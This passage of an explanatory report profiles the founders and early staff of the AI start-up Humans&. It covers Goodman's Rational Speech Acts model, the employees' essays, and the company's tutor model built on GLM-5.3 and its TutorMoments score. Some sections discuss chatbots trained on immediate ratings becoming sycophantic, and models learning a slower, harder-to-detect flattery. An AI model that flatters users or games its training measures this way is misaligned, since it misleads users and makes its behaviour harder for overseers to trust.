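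$$s\left(1 - \frac{R}{P}\right) + \frac{I}{P} = s + \frac{I - sR}{P}$$

The first term on the left is what remains of his old shares and the second is what he buys. If $I$ is less than $sR$, a higher price leaves him with more of the company.

Suppose he owned 10% of Humans& before the round, a made-up figure. Then $sR$ is 10% of $480 million, or $48 million. If he invested $10 million, he would end up with about 9.2% at a valuation of $4.48 billion but only 8.3% at half that valuation. He would therefore gain from a high price even though he was paying it. If he invested $100 million, he would be better off with a low price.

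The $4.48 billion valuation is therefore weaker evidence of what outsiders thought than if an outsider alone had led the round. It is still some evidence, because SV Angel also led and had no founder's shares to protect. The other investors, several of whom see a great many start-ups, could also have refused the price. Humans& would have struggled to raise so much from other people if the valuation had reflected only Harik's enthusiasm for his own company.

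Some of those people already had ties to Harik, however. Felicis's partner describes him as an incredible friend, and GV belongs to the parent company of Google, his former employer. Investors often back people they know, and these investors may know things about him that a stranger would miss, but they are also more likely to give him the benefit of the doubt.

Humans& doesn't appear to have disclosed how much Harik invested. SiliconANGLE named him as co-lead but gave no figure. He presumably invested far more than his usual $25,000, which would have been about 0.005% of the round. Knowing the amount would help in judging both the price and his reasons for investing. If he risked a large part of his own wealth, that would be better evidence that he believes in the company than anything he wrote on launch day.

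## Noah Goodman: research on how people understand each other, and his Stanford post

Noah Goodman is a Stanford psychologist and computer scientist who studies how people work out what others mean. Of the five founders, he has probably done the research closest to what Humans& says it wants to build, and he started it more than a decade before the company existed. He doesn't appear to have said publicly why he joined. He had jobs at both Stanford and Google DeepMind, and he may not have left either one, since there is no report that he did.

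Goodman earned a doctorate in mathematics from the University of Texas at Austin in 2003, according to Stanford University's *Noah Goodman*. The AI safety non-profit LawZero says in its online biography, *Noah Goodman*, that he moved into cognitive science at MIT in 2005 and went to Stanford in 2010, where he runs the Computation and Cognition Lab. The *Curriculum Vitae of Noah D. Goodman* shows that he started there as an assistant professor of psychology and became a professor of computer science as well in 2017.

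### The Rational Speech Acts model

If someone says that some of the guests have left, you will probably conclude that others are still there. The sentence would also be true if everyone had left, but then the speaker would have said "all". The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences in the 1970s by assuming that speakers try to be truthful, informative and brief. Goodman and the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank turned this idea into a calculation, the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model, in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012).

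The model has three layers. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, give the standard formulas. The first layer is a literal listener, who knows what words mean but doesn't think about why the speaker chose them:

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto P(s) \cdot [\![u]\!](s)$$

Here $u$ is what the speaker says and $s$ is something the speaker might mean. $P(s)$ is how likely that meaning was beforehand, and $[\![u]\!](s)$ is 1 if the words are true of it and 0 if they aren't. The symbol $\propto$ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

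The second layer is a speaker who picks words by imagining their effect on the literal listener. The value of saying $u$ to convey $s$ is

$$V(u, s) = \ln P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)$$

and the speaker chooses words with these probabilities:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto e^{\alpha V(u, s)}$$

$C(u)$ is a penalty for saying $u$, for example because it is long, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the speaker favours the best option. If $\alpha$ is 1 and all words have the same penalty, the speaker's probability of choosing a word is proportional to the literal listener's chance of understanding it correctly.

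The third layer is a pragmatic listener, who works backwards from the words to the meaning by asking what such a speaker would have said in each case:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P(s) \cdot P_{S_1}(u \mid s)$$

Suppose a speaker wants to point out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and may use only one word. A literal listener who hears "blue" has a 50% chance of picking the blue circle, while one who hears "circle" is certain to pick it. A speaker who means the circle is therefore twice as likely to say "circle" as "blue". The table shows the speaker's probabilities for every object.

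| What the speaker means | "blue" | "square" | "circle" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Green square | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares the numbers in that column. If all three objects were equally likely to come up, the probability that the speaker means the square is

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/3} = 0.6$$

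and the probability of the circle is 0.4. The literal listener would have been split evenly. The pragmatic listener leans towards the square because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle".

The result depends on $\alpha$ and on what the listener expects beforehand. With $\alpha = 4$, a speaker who means the circle says "blue" only once in 17 times, and the probability of the square rises to 89%. With $\alpha = 1$, if the circle is twice as likely to come up as either square, perhaps because it is the only round thing on the table, the probability that "blue" means the circle is 57%.

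### Testing it on 745 people

*Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012) describes an experiment with 745 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person responded to a single set of three objects, which varied in two respects such as colour and shape, by dividing an imaginary $100 between the possible answers.

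The experiment measured each part of the formula separately. To test the model of the speaker, 206 people bet on which word they would use for a given object. Another 276 heard that someone had used a word they didn't know, and bet on which object it referred to. Their bets supplied the prior, $P(s)$, because they had only the objects themselves to go on. The last 263 people heard a real word and bet on the object.

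The model's predictions correlated with the speakers' bets at 0.98 and with the listeners' bets at 0.99. The prior alone couldn't have produced the listener result, since it correlated with the listeners' bets at only 0.19. But some questions were very easy, because if there is only one circle, everyone knows what "circle" means, and any sensible model will predict that. When Frank and Goodman excluded the cases in which the model predicted 0% or 100%, the correlation was 0.87.

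### Did the researchers choose a model that fitted?

Marcus and Davis (2013), of New York University, thought this kind of result depended too much on the researchers' choices. In RSA, a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two-thirds of the time. But the usual rule in decision theory is to always choose the best option. Listeners who expected speakers to follow that rule would be certain that "blue" meant the square, and the model would fit the data far worse.

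Marcus and Davis also objected to the betting. The instructions told people that they "should divide" their $100 according to how likely they were to use each word, which discouraged them from putting it all on one. Marcus and Davis suspected that if the researchers had simply asked which word people would use for the blue circle, everyone would have said "circle", instead of the 67% observed, but they didn't run that experiment.

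In *Relevant and Robust* (2015), Goodman, Frank and colleagues replied that research on RSA had used the same choice rule throughout. They also argued that "an optimal analysis is not the optimal analysis", presumably meaning that people can behave optimally under one set of assumptions even if other assumptions are also reasonable. In *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis accepted that RSA research had used the rule consistently, but they still wanted a general principle for choosing it, because Bayesian models of other mental abilities used different rules. They added that RSA assumes without justification that the listener knows which words the speaker could have chosen.

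The reply answers fairly well the suspicion that Frank and Goodman picked a rule to suit one set of data, since a rule that researchers keep using can fail in later experiments. But the answer is incomplete because $\alpha$ can still vary, and a high enough value turns the two-thirds rule into the winner-take-all rule that Marcus and Davis preferred. The objection about known words matters more outside the laboratory, where a speaker could have said almost anything instead of choosing from the few words in the game.

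### Do listeners really think about the speaker?

*Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) makes a more basic criticism, that only about 17% of the original items worked like the blue square, where thinking about the speaker favours one object. In about a third, the word's literal meaning was enough to identify the object, and in another 40%, no amount of reasoning could identify it.

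They ran three experiments of their own and compared RSA with a literal listener who also knew which objects people tend to mention. RSA did no better than this simpler model. Listeners seemed to reason about the speaker in only two of 24 conditions, both involving a colour word. In the last experiment, the researchers told participants that they had to choose correctly to disarm a bomb. People found this more engaging, but their reasoning barely improved.

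Sikos and colleagues also reprint results from an earlier replication, which used a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. RSA's speaker is more likely to say "green" or "circle" for the green circle than for either of the other objects, because each of those has a word that applies only to it. But when participants heard an unknown word, they put only 12% on the green circle and 58% on the blue one. Putting those percentages into the formulas gives the predictions below.

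| Word heard | People's choice of the green circle | Literal listener | RSA | RSA with equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "green" | 64% | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| "circle" | 35% | 17% | 24% | 60% |

Here RSA's predictions are closer than the literal listener's for both words, though still too low. This is only one arrangement of objects, so it is weaker evidence than the three experiments, but it suggests that some people were thinking about the speaker. None of the models explains why the two words had such different effects. Sikos and colleagues suggest that people expect a noun like "circle", and that an unexpected adjective makes them stop and think.

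RSA's account of speakers has held up better than its account of listeners. Even in the critical study, people asked to describe an object tended to choose informative words. Listeners often failed to take advantage of this, at least in short online games with strangers and no chance to reply.

### Exaggeration, ignorance and tact

Researchers have since extended RSA beyond coloured shapes. In slides for a talk, Goodman (2018) gave the example "My phone is a hundred years old". A literal listener would have to believe this. In the extended model, the listener is unsure what the speaker is trying to convey. The sentence is a very poor way to convey the phone's age but a good way to convey annoyance with an old phone, so the listener concludes that the phone is a few years old and the owner is fed up with it.

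Scontras and colleagues survey other versions, which allow for speakers who don't know everything or who have goals besides informing. If someone who has looked into only one room says that some of the guests have left, you shouldn't conclude that others are still there. If a friend who hates giving offence calls your novel "interesting", you should allow for the friend's tact. Training a chatbot on people's ratings raises the same problem, because polite praise is weak evidence that an answer was good.

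A listener's interpretation also depends on how well they think the speaker reasons, as the title of *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* indicates. That study used the same kind of game with children and adults as speakers. In October 2026, *Assertion and Belief* applied RSA to language models. It adds rules for different speech acts to the speaker's formula, because someone who asserts something should believe it, while someone reading aloud need only say what is printed.

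### Probabilistic programming

Goodman has also built tools for making calculations like these with probabilistic programs. In a probabilistic program, you write the steps by which something might have happened, including the random ones. You then tell the computer what you observed, and it works out what probably caused it.

A very short program for the three objects could pick an object at random and then pick a word according to the speaker's probabilities. If the computer ran it 900 times and picked each object 300 times, the program would produce "blue" in 150 of the runs with the blue square, 100 of the runs with the blue circle and none of the runs with the green square. The computer would then discard every run that didn't produce "blue". Of the 250 left, 150 would have the blue square, which is the same 60% as before.

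Throwing away runs becomes impractical for larger problems, because almost none of them match what you observed. Much of the work in designing a probabilistic language therefore goes into faster methods. Researchers can describe the problem separately from the method of solving it, so they can add a tactful speaker by changing a few lines instead of deriving new formulas.

Goodman and his colleagues at MIT introduced Church, a probabilistic programming language, in 2008. They named it after the logician Alonzo Church, who invented the lambda calculus, a mathematical theory of functions. Scontras and colleagues describe a version of that calculus with random choices as the basis for models like RSA. Goodman later helped build Pyro at Uber AI Labs, which released it in 2017. Pyro combines probabilistic programs with neural networks, so a program can learn some of its steps from data.

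Harik has worked in this area too. Ramakrishnan lists probabilistic programming among Harik's recent research, and the system Harik built at Google used the same kind of backward reasoning to infer a page's topics from its words. The two founders' shared interest therefore predates Quiet-STaR.

### Stanford, Google DeepMind and Humans&

LawZero describes Goodman as a research scientist at Google DeepMind since 2024, working on AI safety and post-training. SCAI's *Noah Goodman* (2025), a listing for a Singapore conference on AI dated 26 April 2025, calls him a research engineer there. LawZero's title is probably right, because the conference listing may have relied on old material. The listing also calls him an associate professor, and its list of his research interests matches the one on his lab's website, *Noah D. Goodman*, almost word for word.

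He therefore worked at DeepMind within about six months of the start of Humans&. Neither biography mentions Humans& or gives an end date for the DeepMind job. He might have left DeepMind to help start the company, reduced his hours, or kept both jobs for a while. If he left for Humans&, four of the five founders came from frontier labs, not three. This evidence doesn't justify counting him among them, so it is safer to describe him as a professor who co-founded a company. Humans& counts him as a co-founder, although Founded reported that he was an adviser.

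Goodman had combined his Stanford post with a job at Uber before. His CV shows continuous Stanford posts from 2010, including when Uber released Pyro. LawZero's biography of him leaves out Uber, so its omission of Humans& means little. Universities often let professors take leave or spend some of their time on outside work, and it isn't known which arrangement, if any, Goodman has.

Goodman supervised Eric Zelikman's doctorate with Nick Haber, according to Zelikman. Goodman and Zelikman also co-wrote STaR and Quiet-STaR. Both joined frontier AI labs in 2024, and they co-founded Humans& in 2025.

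Goodman doesn't appear to have criticised DeepMind in public. He may have shared Zelikman's criticism of how the labs train models, and he was in a good position to judge it because he had worked on post-training, the stage Zelikman criticises. But he could have had other reasons for starting a company with a former student.

### How much of this research is in the company's plans?

Ramakrishnan writes that Humans& is training models to help users clarify intent, propose plans, negotiate trade-offs and maintain context over time. RSA is most relevant to clarifying intent, because it gives a precise account of how to infer what people mean from what they say and how confident to be in that inference.

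The original model can't ask a question, though. The listener hears one word and has to bet. To decide whether a question is worthwhile, a listener must also know what a mistake would cost. If $p$ is the probability of the best guess, $c$ the cost of being wrong and $q$ the cost of a question that would settle the matter, it is better to ask when

$$q < (1 - p)\,c$$

For example, an assistant hears "blue" and is 60% sure you want the square. If fetching the wrong object wastes ten minutes, guessing wastes four minutes on average, so a question that takes one minute is worth asking. If a mistake wastes only two minutes, the assistant should guess. A model that asks about everything isn't making this comparison any more than a model that never asks.

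Goodman also co-wrote STaR-GATE (2024), which trains a language model to question a simulated user whose preferences it can't see. The training rewards questions that make a good final answer more likely. This work is much closer to the company's stated aim than RSA is, and he did it before the company existed, so he wasn't promoting the company.

RSA is less useful for the rest of Ramakrishnan's list. It assumes that both speaker and listener want the listener to understand, but people who are negotiating may prefer to hide what they would accept. It could in principle track a long conversation by using each conclusion as the prior for the next remark, but the 2012 experiment tested only single words.

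A more speculative link is that RSA and Quiet-STaR both judge something useful if it makes the right answer easier to predict. RSA's speaker values a word by the log probability the listener then gives to the right meaning, and Quiet-STaR rewards a hidden thought by the log probability the model then gives to the right text. A company could train an assistant in the same way, rewarding messages that leave two colleagues with a more accurate idea of what the other wants. But log probabilities are common in machine learning, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

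Humans& doesn't appear to have said that it uses RSA, and most of these connections are inferences from the subject matter. When Ramakrishnan traced the company's approach to its founders' research, he credited Zelikman's simulated users and mentioned Harik's papers, but didn't name Goodman.

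## Yuchen He and the founding employees from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other labs

Less is publicly known about Yuchen He than about the other four founders. Bellan reported at the launch that he had worked on Grok at xAI, and Johnivan (2026) repeated this a day later in *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers*. Neither journalist mentioned where he studied, which versions of Grok he worked on or when he left xAI. He probably left in autumn 2025, around the time Humans& started. He doesn't appear to have explained publicly why he left, and he may not share Zelikman's reasons.

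### Did Yuchen He work at OpenAI?

OpenAI's contributor lists may show an earlier job. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits a Yuchen He and four other people with "inference research". Inference means running a finished model, and researchers try to make it faster and cheaper, for example by having a chip handle many users' requests at once. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists a Yuchen He among well over 100 core contributors to the language abilities of GPT-4o, a later model that could also listen and speak. The accompanying blog post also lists a Yuchen He as an author.

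If the Yuchen He credited in the GPT-4 report is the founder, he probably spent at least a year at OpenAI and moved to xAI in 2024 or 2025. Others had made a similar move. Igor Babuschkin, also credited in the report, co-founded xAI the year it came out. But OpenAI printed only names, so this Yuchen He may be someone else. The name is fairly common, partly because different Chinese names can be spelled the same in the Latin alphabet.

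A rough calculation shows how much the matching name is worth. Suppose that 15% of xAI's researchers had once worked at OpenAI, and that a former OpenAI researcher had an 80% chance of being on one of these lists. Suppose also that there was a 2% chance of a different Yuchen He being on them. The odds that the founder worked at OpenAI are then

$$\frac{0.15}{0.85} \times \frac{0.8}{0.02} \approx 7$$

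or about 88%. If the chance of a namesake were 10%, the probability would fall to about 59%. All these inputs are guesses. The second list doesn't raise the probability much, because the two entries most likely refer to one person, whoever he is. So Yuchen He probably did work at OpenAI, but it would be wrong to report this as a fact unless he or one of the companies confirms it.

None of the five founders came to Humans& directly from OpenAI, and Yuchen He is the only one with any evidence of an earlier job there. Reuters may have been referring to him or to the founding employees when it mentioned former OpenAI researchers.

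### Where the founding employees came from

Johnivan named seven founding employees but didn't say which came from OpenAI or the other places on the company's list. He also wrote that the team had released AI models and other products used by billions of people. That can only refer to earlier jobs, such as Harik's at Google, because Humans& had no product yet.

Three employees have described their own backgrounds: Alexis Ross (2026) in *Why I joined humans&amp; and some (belated) reflections on pursuing AI research*, Taylor Sorensen (2026) in *On joining humans&amp;*, and Niloofar Mireshghallah in *Why I Joined humans&amp;*. Author lists show past work by two more. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists Saurabh Shah among the team behind AI2's open language model, and Varuna Jayasiri co-wrote Quiet-STaR with three of the founders.

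| Founding employee | Before Humans& | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alexis Ross | Doctoral student at MIT, now on a break from her degree | Her essay |
| Taylor Sorensen | Doctoral research on AI and human values | His essay |
| Niloofar Mireshghallah | Meta, with a faculty job at Carnegie Mellon University to follow | Her essay |
| Saurabh Shah | AI2 | Author list of Olmo 3 |
| Varuna Jayasiri | Notbad AI | Author list of Quiet-STaR |
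| Charlie George, Jeremy Berman, Ray Ramadorai, Ziang Li | Not established | Johnivan gives only their names |
| Ani Nrusimha | Not established | Sorensen calls Nrusimha a colleague |

With the five founders, this makes 15 of the roughly 20 people on the team. The employee or employees from OpenAI must be among the last five in the table or the few unnamed employees. No founding employee in the table is known to have come from Google DeepMind either. Goodman, a founder, is the only documented link to it.

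Of the five employees with a known background, only Mireshghallah left one of the large AI companies. Ross and Sorensen came from universities, Shah from a non-profit institute and Jayasiri from a small company. The sample is small, and it is skewed because academics are more likely than engineers to have a website explaining a career move. It is still some evidence against the idea that Humans& consists mainly of people who left frontier labs.

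### Questions with no single right answer

The three essays share an argument about what current training leaves out. AI companies have made fast progress in mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers. Mireshghallah and Sorensen think this progress has led developers to treat other questions as if they also had one correct answer.

Mireshghallah gives the example of privacy, which she researches. She says almost all companies want their privacy specialist to write fixed rules and then post-train a model to follow them. She thinks people decide what to share by considering what will happen later. Sharing a fact might raise someone's insurance premiums or embarrass them, but withholding it might lead to deaths.

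Suppose an assistant knows that its user has epilepsy, and a friend who is organising a swimming trip asks the assistant if there is anything to plan for. A rule against revealing medical information would keep the friend ignorant. An assistant that weighed the consequences would tell the friend if

$$c < p\,h$$

where $c$ is the harm done by telling, $p$ is the chance that silence leads to an accident, and $h$ is how bad the accident would be. If telling causes 5 units of embarrassment, and silence carries a 1% chance of an accident that counts as 2,000 units, the right side is 20 and the assistant should speak. If an employer asks about the same user before offering a desk job, $c$ might be 50 and $p$ only 0.1%. The right side is then 2, and the assistant should keep quiet. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

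Rules have advantages that Mireshghallah doesn't discuss. A user can read a rule in advance and know what the assistant will do, but nobody can easily predict its estimates of $p$ and $h$. Someone who wants the information could invent an emergency to raise $p$. Her argument is strongest when there is no time to ask the user. In most cases, a good assistant would avoid the problem by asking first, which is the kind of behaviour Humans& says it wants.

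Sorensen applies the point to whole societies. He thinks differences between people are a strength, for example in science and democracy, and that AI systems should support them. If people ask a chatbot whether an ageing parent should move in with them, and 60% of raters prefer a reply that recommends it, training could turn this mild preference into a near-certain recommendation, as with the weak essay. The other 40% would hardly ever see the answer they thought better.

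Sorensen would rather have models that can work with many views at once. They could guide a discussion as a neutral third party, gather what thousands of people know, or help people understand those who are least like them. But a neutral mediator is hard to build, because the company that trains it has to decide which positions the model treats as reasonable and when a group has really agreed. People on the losing side may not see those decisions as neutral.

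### Choosing what to optimise

Sorensen's second claim resembles Zelikman's complaint about single replies. He argues that modern training is very good at raising whatever score developers choose, usually at the expense of things they forgot to include. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Social media companies optimised for engagement, and teenagers now spend an average of 4.8 hours a day on their products, according to a study he mentions. Similarly, training chatbots on what people immediately prefer can produce sycophancy.

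He suggests measuring whether people achieve their stated goals, whether they still feel good about a conversation days later, and whether the technology helps them form meaningful connections with others. He accepts that these measures are much harder to optimise.

They are probably better targets than a rating given seconds after a reply, but Goodhart's law applies to them too, because someone can feel good for days about a terrible plan. A model that learned to raise this score might become good at making people feel supported, a slower form of flattery that would be harder to detect. Humans& would need several measures and some way of noticing when they diverged.

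### Help that leaves people able to do more

The essays come closest to Peng's objection to Anthropic when they discuss autonomous work. Sorensen writes that current research leads naturally to systems that work for longer and longer without supervision. He thinks this may be fine, even desirable, for tasks that someone can specify perfectly, but in many projects people find out what they want only as they work. He also thinks people get a great deal of meaning from being in control of their lives, so they would be worse off without it even if the work came out well.

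He compares two 2,000-word blog posts, one that a model writes from a two-sentence prompt and one that it writes from a 20-minute recording of someone thinking aloud. The model does all the writing in both cases, but only the second post contains much of the person's own thought. How much the person contributed is a more useful distinction than how many hours the model worked alone.

An AI tutor can supply every answer without teaching the student anything. Ross, who had been working on AI tutors at MIT, names three problems that researchers still have to solve. Models need a better theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what someone else believes. Developers need simulated students to train and test tutors on a large scale, and they need better ways to find groups of students with the same needs.

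For example, a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. A model trained to give correct answers will reply that the sum is 5/6, and the pupil may copy this down and make the same mistake tomorrow. A good tutor would go through something like these steps:

1. It infers that the pupil is adding the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately.
2. It picks a question that will expose the problem, such as 1/2 + 1/2. The pupil's method gives 2/4, which is one half, and most children can see that two halves of a cake don't make half a cake.
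3. It lets the pupil look for what went wrong, and helps only if the pupil gets stuck.
4. It checks the result later with a new sum.

Step 1 requires the kind of inference Goodman studies, from what people say to what they have in mind. To train a model on all four steps, a developer could build simulated pupils with different misunderstandings and reward the tutor when the pupils get the later sum right. Zelikman's simulator of children taking a reading test was an early, much simpler version of such a pupil. It predicted answers but didn't learn from teaching, which these pupils would have to do.

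Ross didn't have to change her subject much to join Humans&, and says she works there on the same types of technical problem. The homework example is less helpful as a guide to AI in general, because homework matters only for what the pupil learns, while someone who asks for a sales report at work mostly wants the report. People at work do sometimes need to understand how a result was reached, but a model that taught them every time would be exhausting.

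Sorensen is least confident of his fourth claim, that people will be more creative if they combine their own strengths with AI's. He thinks many ideas come from an unusual mix of experience. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, credited much of his success to knowing both symbolic logic and electrical engineering when nobody else did. Sorensen worries that if everyone uses the same AI systems in similar ways, their knowledge will become more alike and such mixes will become rarer.

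### Did they leave something or join something?

Of the three accounts, only Mireshghallah's involves leaving a company. She says in *Why I Joined humans&amp;* that she was "fine" at Meta but not very content, because its vision and mission didn't match what she wanted. She wasn't looking for another job. One Thursday in November 2025 she caught up with Zelikman, who described how he thought people should build models. It sounded like the pitch in her own academic job talks. She spoke to the other co-founders over the weekend and resigned on Monday.

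Ross and Sorensen came from academia, not from AI companies. Ross had already shifted her research from explaining how language models work to tutoring, because she wanted it to be useful as well as interesting. She describes her doctoral work as "living out a dream" and says pausing it was a really hard decision. Sorensen had expected to stay in academia and says he left because of "the mission".

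Six people, including the founders Peng, Zelikman and Harik, have given reasons, and most of what they say is about joining Humans&. Only Peng objected to what a named former employer was building. Mireshghallah was mildly dissatisfied with her employer, but by her account it took the conversation with Zelikman to make her leave. Zelikman and Sorensen criticise the whole field, and Harik and Ross write almost entirely about what attracted them to the company.

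Goodman may share the critics' view that developers are aiming at the wrong thing. Sorensen recommends two pieces by him whose titles suggest this, *Interdependence as the objective* and a Wall Street Journal article called *To Build a Better AI, Reverse Its Antisocial Tendencies*. The titles don't show why he joined Humans& or whether he left Google DeepMind.

The employees' essays have some of the same weaknesses as the founders' interviews. Ross published hers on 19 January 2026, the day before the launch, and Sorensen's appeared the same month. Both invite like-minded readers to get in touch, so they also helped with recruitment. Both call the job a "once-in-a-lifetime opportunity", perhaps by coincidence or perhaps because the founders presented it that way.

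None of the three mentions shares in the company, which early employees of start-ups usually receive. Ross organises her essay around *ikigai*, a Japanese idea of a reason for living that combines what you love, what you're good at, what the world needs and what you can be paid for. She mainly discusses what she loves and what the world needs. Mireshghallah says money, fame and power had never appealed to her, and describes Humans& as "pre-seed" when she joined. But by then the press had already reported a possible valuation of $4 billion, so the shares can't have looked worthless. Money could have made the decision easier for all three without being the reason for it.

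Their accounts are still fairly convincing because both had begun this work before they joined Humans&. Ross chose tutoring years before the company existed, and Mireshghallah had argued for her approach to privacy when applying for university jobs. Neither plans to stay in industry for good. Ross intends to have an academic career, and Mireshghallah was already recruiting students for Carnegie Mellon while working at the start-up. Leaving for a university would therefore fit their stated plans and would not suggest that they had fallen out with the company.

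## What Humans&amp; has released, compared with the founders' stated reasons

In January 2026 Humans& promised models that would collaborate with people over long periods, remember them and work with groups. It planned collaboration software that would work like an "AI version of an instant messaging app", a New York Times description repeated by Landymore. After Peng left in July, the company released a model called Ampersand, an assistant called Boba for one-to-one and group chats, and a teaching model called Ampersand Tutor.

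These releases are close to what the company said it would make, but it is harder to tell whether they do what the founders said existing AI failed to do.

### What the sceptics doubted

Landymore questioned the founders' sincerity. He pointed out that AI companies rarely say they are building technology to put people out of work, and prefer phrases like "boosting productivity". He thought AI leaders' coldness had given entrepreneurs a chance to sell a kinder message, whether or not they meant it. He also mocked the idea that Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Google's venture arm were models of human empowerment.

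Other commentators couldn't tell what Humans& would make. In the investors' announcements, Felicis promised a new chapter of AI "built for groups of people" and Ramakrishnan wrote about strengthening organisations and communities, but neither described anything a customer could use. Zelikman and Peng's interview with TechCrunch that week was also mostly about collaboration in general.

The releases answer the second group's criticism, since Boba is recognisably the messaging product that the Times described. They only partly answer Landymore's criticism. Training a model to behave differently takes more effort than saying it should, so a model that did behave differently would be some evidence that the founders are sincere. But an employer could still use a group assistant to operate with fewer staff.

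Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who advocates human-centred AI, was more sympathetic. He told the Times that such designs go back to "the fundamental principle of ensuring human control". By that standard, whether people still make the decisions matters more than how friendly an assistant is.

### "From the ground up"

On 21 January Ramakrishnan wrote that Humans& was training models "from the ground up" to pursue long-term goals through collaboration. Most readers would take this to mean the company would do its own pre-training. But Ampersand Tutor began as GLM-5.3, a finished model from another developer, and Ampersand may well have begun the same way, given the shared name.

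Z.ai, the international brand of the Chinese company Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). The model has 753 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, as ChinaTechNews reported in *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). Z.ai lets other developers download them from its page *GLM-5.3* under a licence written for the model.

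Taken literally, Ramakrishnan's claim is wrong about Ampersand Tutor. He wrote it seven months before GLM-5.3 came out, so he may have been describing a plan that later changed. He may also have meant only that Humans& would design its training around collaboration from the start. Felicis's description of the company as "rebuilding models" with long-term reinforcement learning at their core fits Ampersand Tutor better, because a company can rebuild a model that someone else made.

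The founders' criticism survives this fairly well. Zelikman objected mainly to what developers reward, and a company can change the rewards in post-training without repeating the pre-training. It also saves a great deal of money. But the starting model still matters, because post-training adjusts habits that the model already has. In the earlier example of the weak essay, ideal training multiplied the odds of one reply over another by about 58. Suppose Humans& trained a model to ask a useful question, with the same effect on the odds. If the model originally asked it 1% of the time, it would end up asking it 37% of the time:

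$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 58 \approx 0.59, \qquad \frac{0.59}{1 + 0.59} \approx 37\%$$

If the model originally asked it 20% of the time, the same training would bring this to about 94%.

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 for quite different behaviour. TechNode lists its main strengths as coding, long tasks and cybersecurity. ChinaTechNews reports that Z.ai trained it in simulated developer workstations, on programming challenges that AI agents had written, and that it has found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Z.ai had thus built the model partly for the kind of autonomous work that Peng said had never motivated her, and Humans& retrained it to teach.

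That isn't hypocritical, and it may even help, since a model that can keep track of a long programming task has some of the abilities it needs for a long conversation. GLM-5.3 can also read up to a million tokens at once, about a year of messages for a group of friends who write 2,000 words a day. Some of the memory that Humans& promised could therefore have come with the starting model, though finding the one old remark that matters today is a separate skill. The company does depend on other developers continuing the kind of training its founders criticised, at least while it starts from their models.

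### What TutorMoments measures

The best available measurement of any of the releases is Ampersand Tutor's score on TutorMoments, a test of whether AI tutors know when to help and when to hold back. The research institute Ai2 announced it on 7 August 2026 in Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), and developed it with researchers from several universities and education organisations. It uses transcripts of real online maths lessons with American children in grades 2 to 7, roughly ages 7 to 13. It works like this:

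1. Experienced maths teachers read the transcripts and mark moments when the tutor had to choose between making the problem easier, called scaffolding, and asking the student to think harder, called pushing for rigour.
2. Several teachers describe each moment in their own words. A language model turns the descriptions into labels, and the majority decides which choice was right.
3. The model being tested reads the lesson up to that moment and takes over as the tutor. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays the student. The tutor speaks three times and the student twice.
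4. A scoring program classifies what the tutor did and compares it with the teachers' label.

In one lesson, a student said "four fourths" but could only repeat it when the tutor asked what it meant. The human tutor explained that the same number over the same number equals 1, then asked about 2/2, 3/3 and 4/4. An AI tutor taking over at that point instead suggested thinking of a pizza cut into four pieces and asked what you have with all four. The scoring program counts the pizza example as scaffolding, which earns credit only if the teachers thought the student needed support.

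The test produces three scores, each between 0 and 1. Ai2 also scored the human tutors in the transcripts.

| Score | Share of moments when the tutor did this | Human tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate scaffolding | Gave support to a student who needed it | 0.458 |
| Appropriate rigour | Pushed a student who was ready for more | 0.182 |
| Avoiding over-scaffolding | Didn't make the problem easier than necessary | 0.496 |

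The human scores are very low because the teachers were looking for moments when the tutoring could have gone better, so the scores do not represent human tutoring as a whole. Ai2 therefore warns against concluding that AI tutors outperform people, and the same warning applies to Ampersand Tutor.

The seven models that Ai2 tested tended to help too much when simply told to tutor well. *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, connects this to post-training that rewards helpfulness, which is close to the founders' criticism of the field. The second author, Alexis Ross, had joined Humans& by January 2026, though the paper lists her under MIT.

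Humans& did well on a test that one of its own employees had helped to design, and she presumably knew in detail what it rewards. Her role doesn't invalidate the test, since she is one of 13 authors and 27 teachers supplied the judgements. But the result would be more convincing if the model also did well on a test by people with no connection to the company.

### From 0.500 to 0.754

The reported overall scores are 0.500 for GLM-5.3 and 0.754 for Ampersand Tutor. The difference is almost certainly too large to be luck. If the overall score behaves like a simple share of moments, and the comparison used only 100 of them, the standard error of the difference would be

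$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100} + \frac{0.754 \times 0.246}{100}} \approx 0.07$$

The rise of 0.254 is nearly four times that. (This treats the moments as independent, which is only roughly true because many come from the same lesson.)

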